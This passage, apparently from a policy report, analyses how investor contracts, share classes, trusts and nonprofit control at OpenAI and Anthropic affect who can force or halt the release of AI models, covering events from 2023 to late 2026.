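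OpenAI announced that it was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria", which implies that it had previously needed Microsoft's agreement to release at least some of them. This is the clearest sign in the public terms that a funder's contract limited the form of a release. The limit apparently still applies to models that fail the criteria, which OpenAI did not publish. Microsoft had a commercial reason to want this limit, since anybody can run an open-weight model without paying for Azure or OpenAI's API. The same restriction could also keep dangerous weights off the internet, so a funder's control over release does not always make release more likely.

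OpenAI could also now offer its API to US national security customers on any cloud. Azure's exclusivity had previously affected which parts of the government OpenAI could serve, and how.

The contracts restricted Microsoft as well as OpenAI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft had previously agreed not to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and the new agreement lifted that ban. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the agreement would limit how much compute Microsoft could use. OpenAI described those limits as far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

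### The dispute over Amazon

Microsoft's exclusive rights became a serious problem for OpenAI in February 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in the company. Marketing Edge reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the main rival to Microsoft's Azure, would also become the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. But Microsoft still had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which process each request without keeping anything from earlier ones.

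OpenAI and Amazon instead planned a "stateful" product, an environment that keeps track of an AI agent's work from one step to the next. They had technical reasons for this, since agents often use several tools, wait for human approval and have to resume after an interruption. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* points out that the distinction also had a legal purpose, because such an environment fell outside Microsoft's exclusive right. Azure would still host any stateless call the Amazon product made to an OpenAI model.

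On the day it announced the new funding, OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that their agreement had always allowed for partnerships of this kind. The statement also said that Azure would continue to host Frontier and that Microsoft would share in revenue from OpenAI's deals with other cloud companies. The two companies seem to have agreed less in private. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that Microsoft feared a breach of the Azure contract, and that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, personally negotiated new terms over several weeks.

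The evidence for a dispute comes from press reports, but the companies' own actions support it. Two months after announcing that nothing had changed, they rewrote the terms that had restricted OpenAI. Microsoft's contract had limited where OpenAI could sell and probably influenced how it designed a product. A model available only through Azure may be of little use to a business that keeps its data on AWS. Still, the dispute was about which cloud company would sell OpenAI's technology, and neither side is reported to have wanted to keep a model off the market.

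### The April 2026 amendment

The new terms, which OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, ended Microsoft's exclusivity and left OpenAI free to choose its distributors. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI products on its cloud, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The Decoder reported that the share had been 20 per cent.

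| Term | 2023 agreement | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, but not for AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products through 2032, including after AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Sales on other clouds | None; Azure hosts everything | Some products, but APIs stay on Azure until AGI | All products, though Azure normally gets them first |
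| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | A share of revenue until a panel verifies AGI | A share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to the panel | No longer affects the revenue share |

OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. Microsoft gained certainty, because a declaration of AGI could no longer end the payments early. OpenAI gained a cap on the payments and the freedom to sell through other clouds immediately, without first having to convince a panel that it had built AGI. The clause OpenAI gave up had already lost most of its value to the public, because Microsoft had secured rights to post-AGI models six months earlier.

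In October 2025, Tom's Hardware put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at 20 per cent of revenue, and the percentage did not change in April. If OpenAI earned $50 billion in a year, all of it covered by the agreement, Microsoft would receive $10 billion. If OpenAI withheld a model that would have brought in $8 billion of that revenue, Microsoft would lose $1.6 billion and OpenAI would lose $6.4 billion, less whatever it saved by not running the model. The published terms include no minimum payment, so Microsoft could not claim the missing money or order OpenAI to release the model.

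The cap on total payments is $38 billion, according to a report by The Information that Reuters (2026) could not verify. At a revenue share of 20 per cent, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue, which PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) forecasts for around 2028. After that, Microsoft would earn nothing from new sales through the revenue share, so the share would no longer give it a reason to want more releases, though its shares in OpenAI still would.

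One remaining term could affect the timing of a release. OpenAI has to launch its products on Azure before any other cloud, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Suppose OpenAI has a model ready in March that AWS can run immediately but Azure can't run until May. If Microsoft declines to support it, OpenAI can go ahead on AWS. If Microsoft wants the model but isn't ready, the published wording suggests that OpenAI may have to wait, and it includes no deadline. The term could therefore delay a release but not force one, because it applies only to products that OpenAI decides to ship.

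Microsoft kept earning from OpenAI without exclusivity. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter ending in September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising.

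## Shares without votes and a trust that elects the board: Anthropic

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came mainly from commercial contracts, while Anthropic limits its funders' influence mainly through its shares. Anthropic sells investors a claim on its profits, but most of the votes and board seats belong to people who did not pay for them. A group that had left OpenAI founded the company in 2021, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Google and Amazon are among its largest investors, but neither can vote on general company matters. The public can buy voting shares, but seven founders can outvote all public shareholders, and a trust with no financial stake chooses most of the directors.

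### What public benefit law changes

Anthropic is a PBC incorporated in Delaware, as most large American companies are. Its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and its directors must balance this purpose against the interests of shareholders and others. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider the public's interests only to make the company more valuable to its shareholders in the long run.

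The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter does not specify how much weight a PBC's directors must give each interest. They meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose Fernhill were a PBC, and holding back its new model would cost it $40 million, as in case A. Its directors could hold the model back without breaching their duty to Corrigan. They could also release it if they had read the test results and had no conflict of interest. The law therefore protects directors who put revenue first almost as well as it protects cautious directors from their investors.

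In July 2026, a Delaware court showed how wide this protection is. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the case, which concerned MPower Financing, a student lender and PBC that was running short of cash. A committee of independent directors accepted new financing from two existing lenders, which let them raise their share of the common stock from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Other shareholders sued, relying on a rule that directors who sell control of a company must seek the highest price. The court dismissed the claim, holding that this rule does not bind the directors of a PBC.

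An AI developer's board could use this ruling to turn down a rich buyer it did not trust. But the ruling also let lenders take control of a PBC after the kind of bad results that, in Aghion and Bolton's model, shift control to investors. PBC status does not prevent a board from giving a funder control.

### Who can sue, and for what

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Those who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. A hospital attacked by criminals using a newly released model could not sue to enforce the duty, though it might have other legal claims.

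Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier to bring a case. At the valuation of its spring funding round, 2 per cent of the company was worth about $19 billion. It then listed at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Two per cent would be worth $30 billion at that valuation, but the lower threshold of $2 million now applies, which is 24,097 shares at the offer price. The law uses the shares' value on the day the case begins, so the number of shares needed changes with the market. At $50 a share, it would be 40,000.

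The Delaware Code does not reserve this right to sue for shareholders with votes. Google could sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting its financial interests as a shareholder, and a few wealthy shareholders who cared about safety could sue them for neglecting the public interest.

Either group would find it hard to win because the law defers so much to directors, and it is unclear what they would get if they did, since the law names no remedy. A court could perhaps order the directors to consider an interest they had ignored, but it is unlikely to make them pay damages. Under the rules on directors' personal liability, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the company's charter provides otherwise. Owning shares does not usually create a conflict by itself, so a director with billions of dollars in Anthropic stock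 can count as disinterested when the board discusses a release.

PBCs must also report to their shareholders at least every two years on how well they have served their purpose. They choose their own objectives and standards for this report, and the law does not require them to publish it.

### Why Anthropic added a trust

When Anthropic introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, it said it did not think its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) was enough. The law allows a PBC's directors to consider the public, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Customers and suppliers can demand better terms from a company that harms them, but the general public has no contract to negotiate, and Anthropic expected AI to affect the public more than most products do. It therefore wanted its directors to answer to somebody other than investors.

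The LTBT holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic had written an earlier version of the trust, a committee, into its first investment documents in 2021. Anthropic's board chose the original trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

The trust was to elect more of the board as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few people involved in its decisions, and that a gradual start would leave time to correct mistakes. Investors who joined in the 2023 funding round or later received the right to elect one director.

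The trust gained its board majority on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026), lists who chose each of the seven directors. The trust also appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Jay Kreps, who served until May. Common shareholders elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei. Preferred shareholders elected Yasmin Razavi.

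Kreps resigned about a month after Narasimhan joined, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors the trust had chosen and three it had not, so the trust no longer had the majority it had waited three years to get. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei could break a tie. The directors may never have divided along these lines, but the trust is supposed to matter in emergencies, when they might.

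The trust's membership has changed even more. Of the original five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. Lichtenberg lists three other trustees at that time: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty.

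### The five classes of shares

Anthropic redesigned its share structure for the listing. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of common stock, two that carry economic rights and three that exist only to allocate control.

| Class | Holder | Economic rights | Control rights | What ends or limits the control rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Full | One vote per share | Together, never more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote while Class F exists |
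| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | No vote, except where the law requires one | Becomes Class A, with a vote, on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No expiry date; founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz |
| F | A company belonging to seven founders (one share) | None | 50.1 per cent of the general vote, including elections for the other three directors | Ends after fewer than three founders have remained members for 90 days |
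| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters | Has no say on anything else |

Some very large stakes are in Class N, so a partner that competes with Anthropic can profit from it without helping to choose its directors. Google's stake was worth about $135 billion in June 2026, or 14 per cent of Anthropic's value (Nolan, 2026). Amazon then held a mixture of preferred stock and loans that could turn into shares. If Google sold its shares to a pension fund, the fund could vote, but its votes would dilute only those of other Class A holders, and the founders would still have 50.1 per cent.

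Anthropic also placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, in a fund of its own. They were worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, the fund can give money to nonprofits or support the company's mission in other ways. The shares have no votes, so the fund does not give anybody another way to control the company.

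### Control by seven founders

Before 2026, Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company had begun planning to give them some, to protect them from outside shareholders. Anthropic then asked existing shareholders to approve the change, according to the same outlet's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

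The single Class F share always carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The founders could therefore defeat a resolution demanding faster releases even if every Class A shareholder supported it. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F votes (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Public shareholders can decide a general vote only if no four founders agree, in which case the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. For example, if one founder abstains, the rest split three against three, and 70 per cent of the Class A votes favour the resolution, then 70 per cent of the Class F votes will too, and it will pass.

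Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. Alphabet's founders need to keep their Class B shares to keep their votes, but Lichtenberg notes that an Anthropic founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still have a say over the Class F vote.

Separating the vote from the money in this way weakens the founders' financial interest in releasing a model, but only if they give their shares away. Each of them owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. If withholding a model reduced Anthropic's value by 5 per cent, each founder would lose about $1 billion, while a trustee would lose nothing. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. After that, the same decision would cost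 each of them about $200 million, which is still a strong reason to want the model on sale.

Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It may be right about these seven, but the arrangement also depends on who succeeds them. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that each founder can name successors in a confidential ranked list. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began, and the company still says it is fair to call him a co-founder, but he has no part in the Class F vote.

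When the Class F share expires, the trust will keep its right to elect most of the board. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies have used such terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace all the directors in one election. At Anthropic, even a buyer with every Class A share could normally fill only three of the seven seats.

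### From a shareholder's wish to a model's release

Suppose Anthropic's executives decide to hold back a new model, and Google wants it on the market. Google has no general vote. It could complain to the trustees, but they do not answer to Google and would not lose money if Google sold its shares. It could sue the directors but would probably lose. As an investor, Google can do little more than persuade. But it also supplies Anthropic with computing capacity, and a supply contract can give it rights that its shares do not.

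The public shareholders have hardly more influence. They could propose a resolution, but the founders could vote it down. Even if it passed, it would usually only be advice to the board, because Delaware law leaves a company's management to its directors. The shareholders would need the founders' support to replace three of the directors and the trust's support to replace the other four.

Suppose the executives want to release the model, and the trustees consider it too dangerous. The trustees cannot order them to stop. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can offer advice, as they did over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. They can also ask the four directors they elect to intervene,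 and replace any who refuse. Those four could outvote the other three and tell Dario Amodei to hold the model back, or dismiss him if he refused.

This route is slow, and the trustees might learn of the danger only days before the release. According to loops, Anthropic must warn them before certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of its shares. But advance notice is weaker than a veto, and an ordinary release to customers may not count as a transfer. Acting late could still help, because Anthropic usually sells access to its models rather than publishing their weights, so it can withdraw a model that proves dangerous.

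Bilanz describes the trust as able to block important decisions, which fits the prospectus only if the trust does so through the board. Its formal position there is strong as long as it keeps its seats filled. In October 2026, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. They could hear about a risky release well before the trustees did.

The founders also have influence over the people who supervise them. Because the trust controls most board elections, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the committee, KSL reports. Such committees normally suggest director candidates, although only the trust can fill its own four seats.

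### Who can overrule the trust

Under the original design, large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities were to rise as the trust gained more directors. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was "rare to get something like this right on the first try".

Anthropic did not say how large the supermajorities had to be. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* fairly argued that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked. A few large investors might have been able to abolish the trust during a dispute over a release if that took only 60 per cent of the shares. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the founders or a handful of sympathetic employees could probably have saved it.

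The trust agreement allows some long-standing shareholders to enforce it. The forum post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* treated this as a possible loophole, but this related worry now looks less serious. An independent source later told the post's author that the arrangement is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules. Someone needs this power because the LTBT exists to serve a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees.

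As of October 2026, Anthropic's charter had no provision letting shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict whom the trust can appoint. The paper argued that the public has an interest in seeing both documents because they help determine who governs increasingly capable AI models.

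After reading the prospectus later that month, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is consistent with earlier plans, reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), for employees' shares to provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Outside investors can no longer win a general vote if the founders vote together against them. If overruling the trust required even a simple majority in such a vote, outside investors would need the founders' help.

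The change makes the trust safer from investors, but not from the people it is meant to supervise. Most of the founders still work at Anthropic, and two of them run it. Employees may be more cautious than investors, since many joined for the company's mission, but those who own shares also gain when a new model sells well. These employees are among the "superstakeholders" that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned about, and the Class E shares give them a formal vote. There is some protection in that both groups must agree, so the founders cannot remove the check on their own.

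Anthropic has a reasonable case for allowing some kind of override. The trustees choose their own successors, so without an override nobody could correct them if they became careless or started to pursue some other goal. But this does not explain why Anthropic kept the terms secret for so long. Publishing them would not have made the trust harder to amend, and it would have let outsiders judge how independent the trustees were.

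### Whether the trustees can do the job

Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about AI. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. None of the four trustees in October 2026 is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists that field first among the expertise it wants on the trust.

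The trustees' main task is to choose directors, and experience running institutions helps with that. Anthropic wanted them to deal with long-range questions, not ordinary commercial decisions. One such question is whether its leaders have good reason to test models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. A former central banker may be better than a machine learning researcher at noticing that a company rewards its managers for the wrong things.

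However, the trustees would need technical judgement in the cases where their role matters most. If the executives and the safety staff disagreed about whether a model was too dangerous to release, the trustees would have to decide whom to believe before they replaced any directors. They could hire advisers, but would still have to choose among them. The trustees have no stake in Anthropic's profits, which removes one reason to get this wrong but doesn't make them better informed than the managers, who control most of the evidence.

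The vacancies may be a more practical problem. In early October, weeks before one of the largest listings in history, a seat on the trust and one of the trust's seats on the board were both empty. The trust needs four directors willing to act together, and for several months it had at most three. Anthropic's prospectus promises that the trust's directors will form a majority of the *authorised* board members, so an empty seat counts towards that majority even though nobody is there to vote.

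### What investors gave up

Anthropic's structure is a counterexample to the strongest claim about commercial funding, that a company cannot take it without giving investors control over release. Investors supplied well over $100 billion, but none of them can force a model's release by voting. The existing shareholders accepted this knowingly, since Anthropic needed their approval to give the founders control. Anthropic warned new shareholders that their votes would generally not affect the outcome, and they still bought at a price above the range it had first suggested.

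The contract theory can explain why buyers accepted shares without votes, since Anthropic had strong sales and did not depend on any one investor. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of that, according to Mowshowitz. The founders' large shareholdings may also have reassured buyers that the founders would not hold models back without good reason.

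Anthropic's strong finances also make the listing weak evidence about what investors would accept from a developer in trouble. Its commitments to buy compute came to roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's estimate, more than three times its cash, including the money it raised in November. It can pay for them out of revenue as long as sales keep growing. If sales fell, it might have to raise money from investors who knew it had few alternatives, as MPower did. The founders and the trust could refuse to give those investors control, but the company might then run out of money. PBC law would protect the directors if they agreed to give up control.

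## A nonprofit in charge of a company: OpenAI

Unlike Anthropic, which began as a company and added a trust to choose most of its directors, OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a company to raise money. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of that company's directors, even though investors and employees own about three quarters of the shares. OpenAI has had three legal structures since 2015. Investors gained economic rights with each change, and the nonprofit gave up some of its control in the latest.

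### Three structures

OpenAI registered in Delaware in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders. Its legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, rather than to advance "the private gain of any person", according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. Donors could ask for a role, as Open Philanthropy did when it obtained a board seat, but they could not own part of OpenAI or share in its income.

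In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit company that offered investors a capped return. The nonprofit managed this company directly, so its board could overrule any business decision, including a release decision. Investors such as Microsoft had only the influence their contracts gave them.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a different arrangement, in which a new public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would pursue charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, points out that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

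The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, reviewed the plan. OpenAI dropped it in May 2025 after "engagement and prompting" from the two officials, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The restructuring that OpenAI completed on October 28, 2025 still created a PBC but left the nonprofit in charge of its board.

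| | Nonprofit, 2015 | Capped-profit company, 2019 | PBC, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What funders could own | Nothing | A share of profits up to a cap | Ordinary shares with no cap |
| What funders could decide | Only what a donor negotiated | Only what a contract added | Removal of some directors, by a two-thirds vote; also what a contract adds |
| What the nonprofit controlled | Everything | Everything, as the company's manager | The choice of directors, and safety and security decisions |
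| What the nonprofit could earn | All income | A small stake (reportedly about 2 per cent) and all profits above the caps | About 26 per cent of the shares, and possibly more later |
| Priority of the mission over profit | Always | Always | On safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |

No investor could have forced the last of these changes by vote. OpenAI wanted the new structure so it could raise capital and attract staff. The need for money therefore weakened the nonprofit's control even though no funder used a control right, much as resource dependence theory would predict. The attorneys general, who had no money at stake, preserved part of what the nonprofit would otherwise have lost.

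### The stock that controls the board

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors while it holds this stock, and it can also remove them. Anthropic's Class N shares, by contrast, have no general vote.

The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or issue more Class N stock. With some exceptions, it also needs approval to create new shares that vote in board elections. Without this last condition, the company could give investors seats on the board without changing the Foundation's stock.

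Other shareholders have one power over the directors, which is voting to remove them. The company's certificate of incorporation allows removal by a two-thirds vote of shareholders, Not For Private Gain reported, but the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The Foundation's ordinary shares make such a vote hard to win. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors 47 per cent. If every share has one vote, supporters of a removal that the Foundation opposed would need about 90 per cent of the remaining shares, which they could not reach without Microsoft. If new share issues diluted the Foundation to 20 per cent, supporters would need about 83 per cent of the rest.

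Even if investors voted to remove a director, they could not choose the successor, and the Foundation could appoint somebody with the same views. But directors who know that investors can dismiss them may become less willing to hold back a profitable model, which would give investors some influence.

### What would happen if the Foundation sold its shares

The Foundation's 26 per cent stake, worth about $130 billion in October 2025, is an economic right separate from the power that comes with Class N. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still control the board. OpenAI's 2024 proposal would have left the nonprofit with shares but no control.

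A sale of the Foundation's stake would affect release decisions in two ways. First, investors could remove directors more easily, because the Foundation would no longer have ordinary shares to vote against removal. Investors would need two thirds of all the shares, and the buyers might vote with them.

The sale would also remove the Foundation's financial reason to want a release. If withholding a model reduced OpenAI's value by 5 per cent, a $130 billion stake would lose $6.5 billion. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so the loss would equal more than six years of spending at that rate. After a sale, the Foundation would be in much the same position as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

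The Foundation also has a warrant, which OpenAI's *Our structure* says will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The October 2025 figures valued the company at about $500 billion, so that rise would take its value above $5 trillion even if OpenAI issued no new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could give the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution.

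OpenAI presents the Foundation's equity in the company as an advantage. Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation can spend on its philanthropic work. That is true, but owning shares also makes the Foundation a less impartial judge of the company.

The Foundation could instead give up its Class N stock and keep its shares. The California memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or an amendment that weakens its Class N rights. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not an automatic veto. The notice requirement does not cover an ordinary sale of the Foundation's shares.

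### What directors may weigh in safety decisions

Directors of a PBC usually have a duty to balance different interests, but on safety and security, OpenAI's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

Under this rule, Fernhill's directors could not count Corrigan's share of the $40 million it would cost to hold back their model.

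However, a director could argue that money serves the mission, because sales pay for safety research and profits increase the value of shares that the Foundation will spend on curing diseases. The rule seems to bar directors from considering a $6.5 billion loss to the Foundation as a loss to a stockholder, but may let them consider it as a loss to humanity. A court might reject this reasoning as a way around the rule, but directors who sincerely believed it would be hard to catch.

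It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. Bracy notes that the company's articles do not define "safety and security decisions". The rule must cover whether to release a model that can attack computer networks, and it presumably does not cover the price of a subscription. It may or may not cover a customer's request to use a model for surveillance. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering lobbying. If the company treats a question as purely commercial, its directors go back to balancing interests, including those of investors.

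### A committee that can halt a release

The Foundation's main power over release belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). The board gave the committee more authority that September, in a written decision that OpenAI has not published.

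The committee can now require the company to reduce a model's risks, and can halt its release, even if the model meets the risk thresholds that would otherwise permit release. The memorandum also required the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

OpenAI's committee can order a halt without the agreement of the company's board. Anthropic's trustees have less direct power, since they can act only through the directors they elect. OpenAI's committee cannot make the company release anything, so a funder that gained control of the committee could stop it from blocking a release but could not use it to launch a product.

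The power has some weak points. Foundation directors serve on the committee part-time, and they depend on the company for most of what they know about a model. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", which is an odd description of a body that can halt any release. He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, so this may not be his full view of its role.

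The Foundation's board could presumably also change who serves on the committee. OpenAI must notify the California attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require notice of a new member. A board that disliked the committee's decisions might find it easier to replace the members than to take away their powers.

### Largely the same people on both boards

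When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, were also directors of the company. If the Foundation's board had then considered dismissing the company's directors for neglecting safety, those seven would have been voting on their own removal.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company. That goes too far, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, although the decision was reversed. The criticism better fits the later board, whose members largely defer to Altman, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

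Not For Private Gain concludes from the overlap that, if most Foundation directors are loyal to the company, the power to appoint its board mainly protects those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. The arrangement could therefore be quite effective at keeping investors out of release decisions but do little to stop commercial motives from influencing them.

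OpenAI says the shared membership avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, since a separate board might receive information late or block decisions it did not understand. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their different duties. The training can remind them which duty applies, but it cannot give the Foundation a second opinion on the company's decisions.

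The main safeguard is that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, so he has no duty to the company's shareholders when he decides whether a model is safe. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees and receives the same information as its directors, but he cannot vote. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay.

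The OpenAI Foundation added a second director of this kind, Paul Christiano, in September 2026. He also joined the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He works for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

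In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the AI industry in general was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of this catastrophe at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. Given these views, it seems unlikely that he was chosen for his deference. He also said that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

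Christiano's appointment came shortly before a deadline. Delaware required that by late October 2026 at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on the company's board. Christiano and Kolter meet that condition. California's condition refers to a "current" director besides the chair. If that means someone already on the board in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the existing directors would have had to leave the company's board. OpenAI's account, in which a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone, fits this stricter reading better.

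The two boards still overlapped after Christiano arrived. Two other new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. If nobody had left by September, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also served on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano could not replace the company's directors without the support of at least four of those nine. They have a better chance of stopping a release, because a smaller committee with its own authority makes that decision.

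### Who can enforce a charitable mission

OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit everybody, but a member of the public cannot ordinarily sue to enforce it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

This gives the public a stronger representative than it has at Anthropic, where only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In principle, either attorney general could act if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. But their legal power is over the nonprofit, which now manages less of OpenAI than it did before 2025.

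The restructuring agreements partly make up for this with specific promises that are easier to check than a general duty. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which Delaware does not require of other PBCs. Its senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major transactions. A court in San Francisco will settle disputes, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

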